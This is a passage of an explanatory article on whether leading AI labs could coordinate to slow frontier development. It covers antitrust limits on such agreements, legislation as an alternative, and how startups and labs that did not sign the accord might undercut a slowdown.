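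Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If all labs published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. Immediate publication would also share the findings with Chinese labs, so slowing the domestic race this way would narrow the gap between US and Chinese labs.

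### Antitrust limits on an agreement

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to improve their models more slowly, their customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement like one to produce less. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging". Infobae reports that his second step would need an exemption from the US government.

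Some cooperation carries less legal risk. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. He supports distinguishing standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The accord avoids the hardest question because it doesn't address speed. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan also cites, warned that the signatories' regular meetings could still raise antitrust concerns.

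A law would largely avoid this problem, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. It would also reach companies that refused to join. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's argument in September that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, which improves the prospects for such a law, but The Straits Times expects a clash with Trump, who opposes broad restrictions.

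### What new entrants do to an agreement

In early 2023, a voluntary agreement among the leading American labs would have needed the signatures of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By September 2026, such an agreement also needed xAI's and Meta's, and all five labs signed the accord. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, sells chips to most of them. The startup labs Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Discovery Loop and Reflection AI did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese lab.

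The startups' absence matters little to an accord about audits, but it would matter to an agreement on speed if one of them could overtake the labs that slowed down. Thinking Machines' best model in July 2026 was about as good as GPT-5 had been 11 months earlier. A company that far behind, advancing at the leaders' usual rate, would need nearly a year to catch up if they stopped entirely and almost two years if they went at half speed. Anthropic's six-week delay is far too short to let such a company catch up.

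Matching the leaders' usual pace would also be expensive for the startup. xAI needed tens of billions of dollars for its second data centre, while the 29 startup labs counted by The Economist had raised a combined $23 billion. Anthropic raised about three and a half times that in its share sale. xAI is a more serious worry because it was only about five months behind in August and already had the data centres. An agreement on speed might therefore hold for some time without Thinking Machines, but it would be much weaker without xAI or Meta.

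That could change if the slowdown lasted. Investors and researchers who disliked the limits could move to a startup that had not accepted them, along with some of the money that now goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. A startup might also find a method that needs far less compute. Flapping Airplanes is looking for one, and if it found one, nobody could predict from its present budget how quickly it would catch up. An agreement that covers only the largest companies is most vulnerable to a startup catching up, while a law could apply to any American company whose models reached a certain level.

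Newcomers object that such a law would protect the companies already at the top. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video startup Argil, says that rules designed for labs with many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and keep others out. The American Conservative calls the result a cartel. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which is more than the $180 million Flapping Airplanes had raised in total by January 2026.

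A startup would not need so large a contract, and a law aimed at frontier models would not apply to most startups. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so under a similar law a lab still catching up could use its newest model for research immediately. The startup would feel the full burden when it caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. By then it would probably have raised billions of dollars, but it would face the rules for the first time just as it became a serious competitor.
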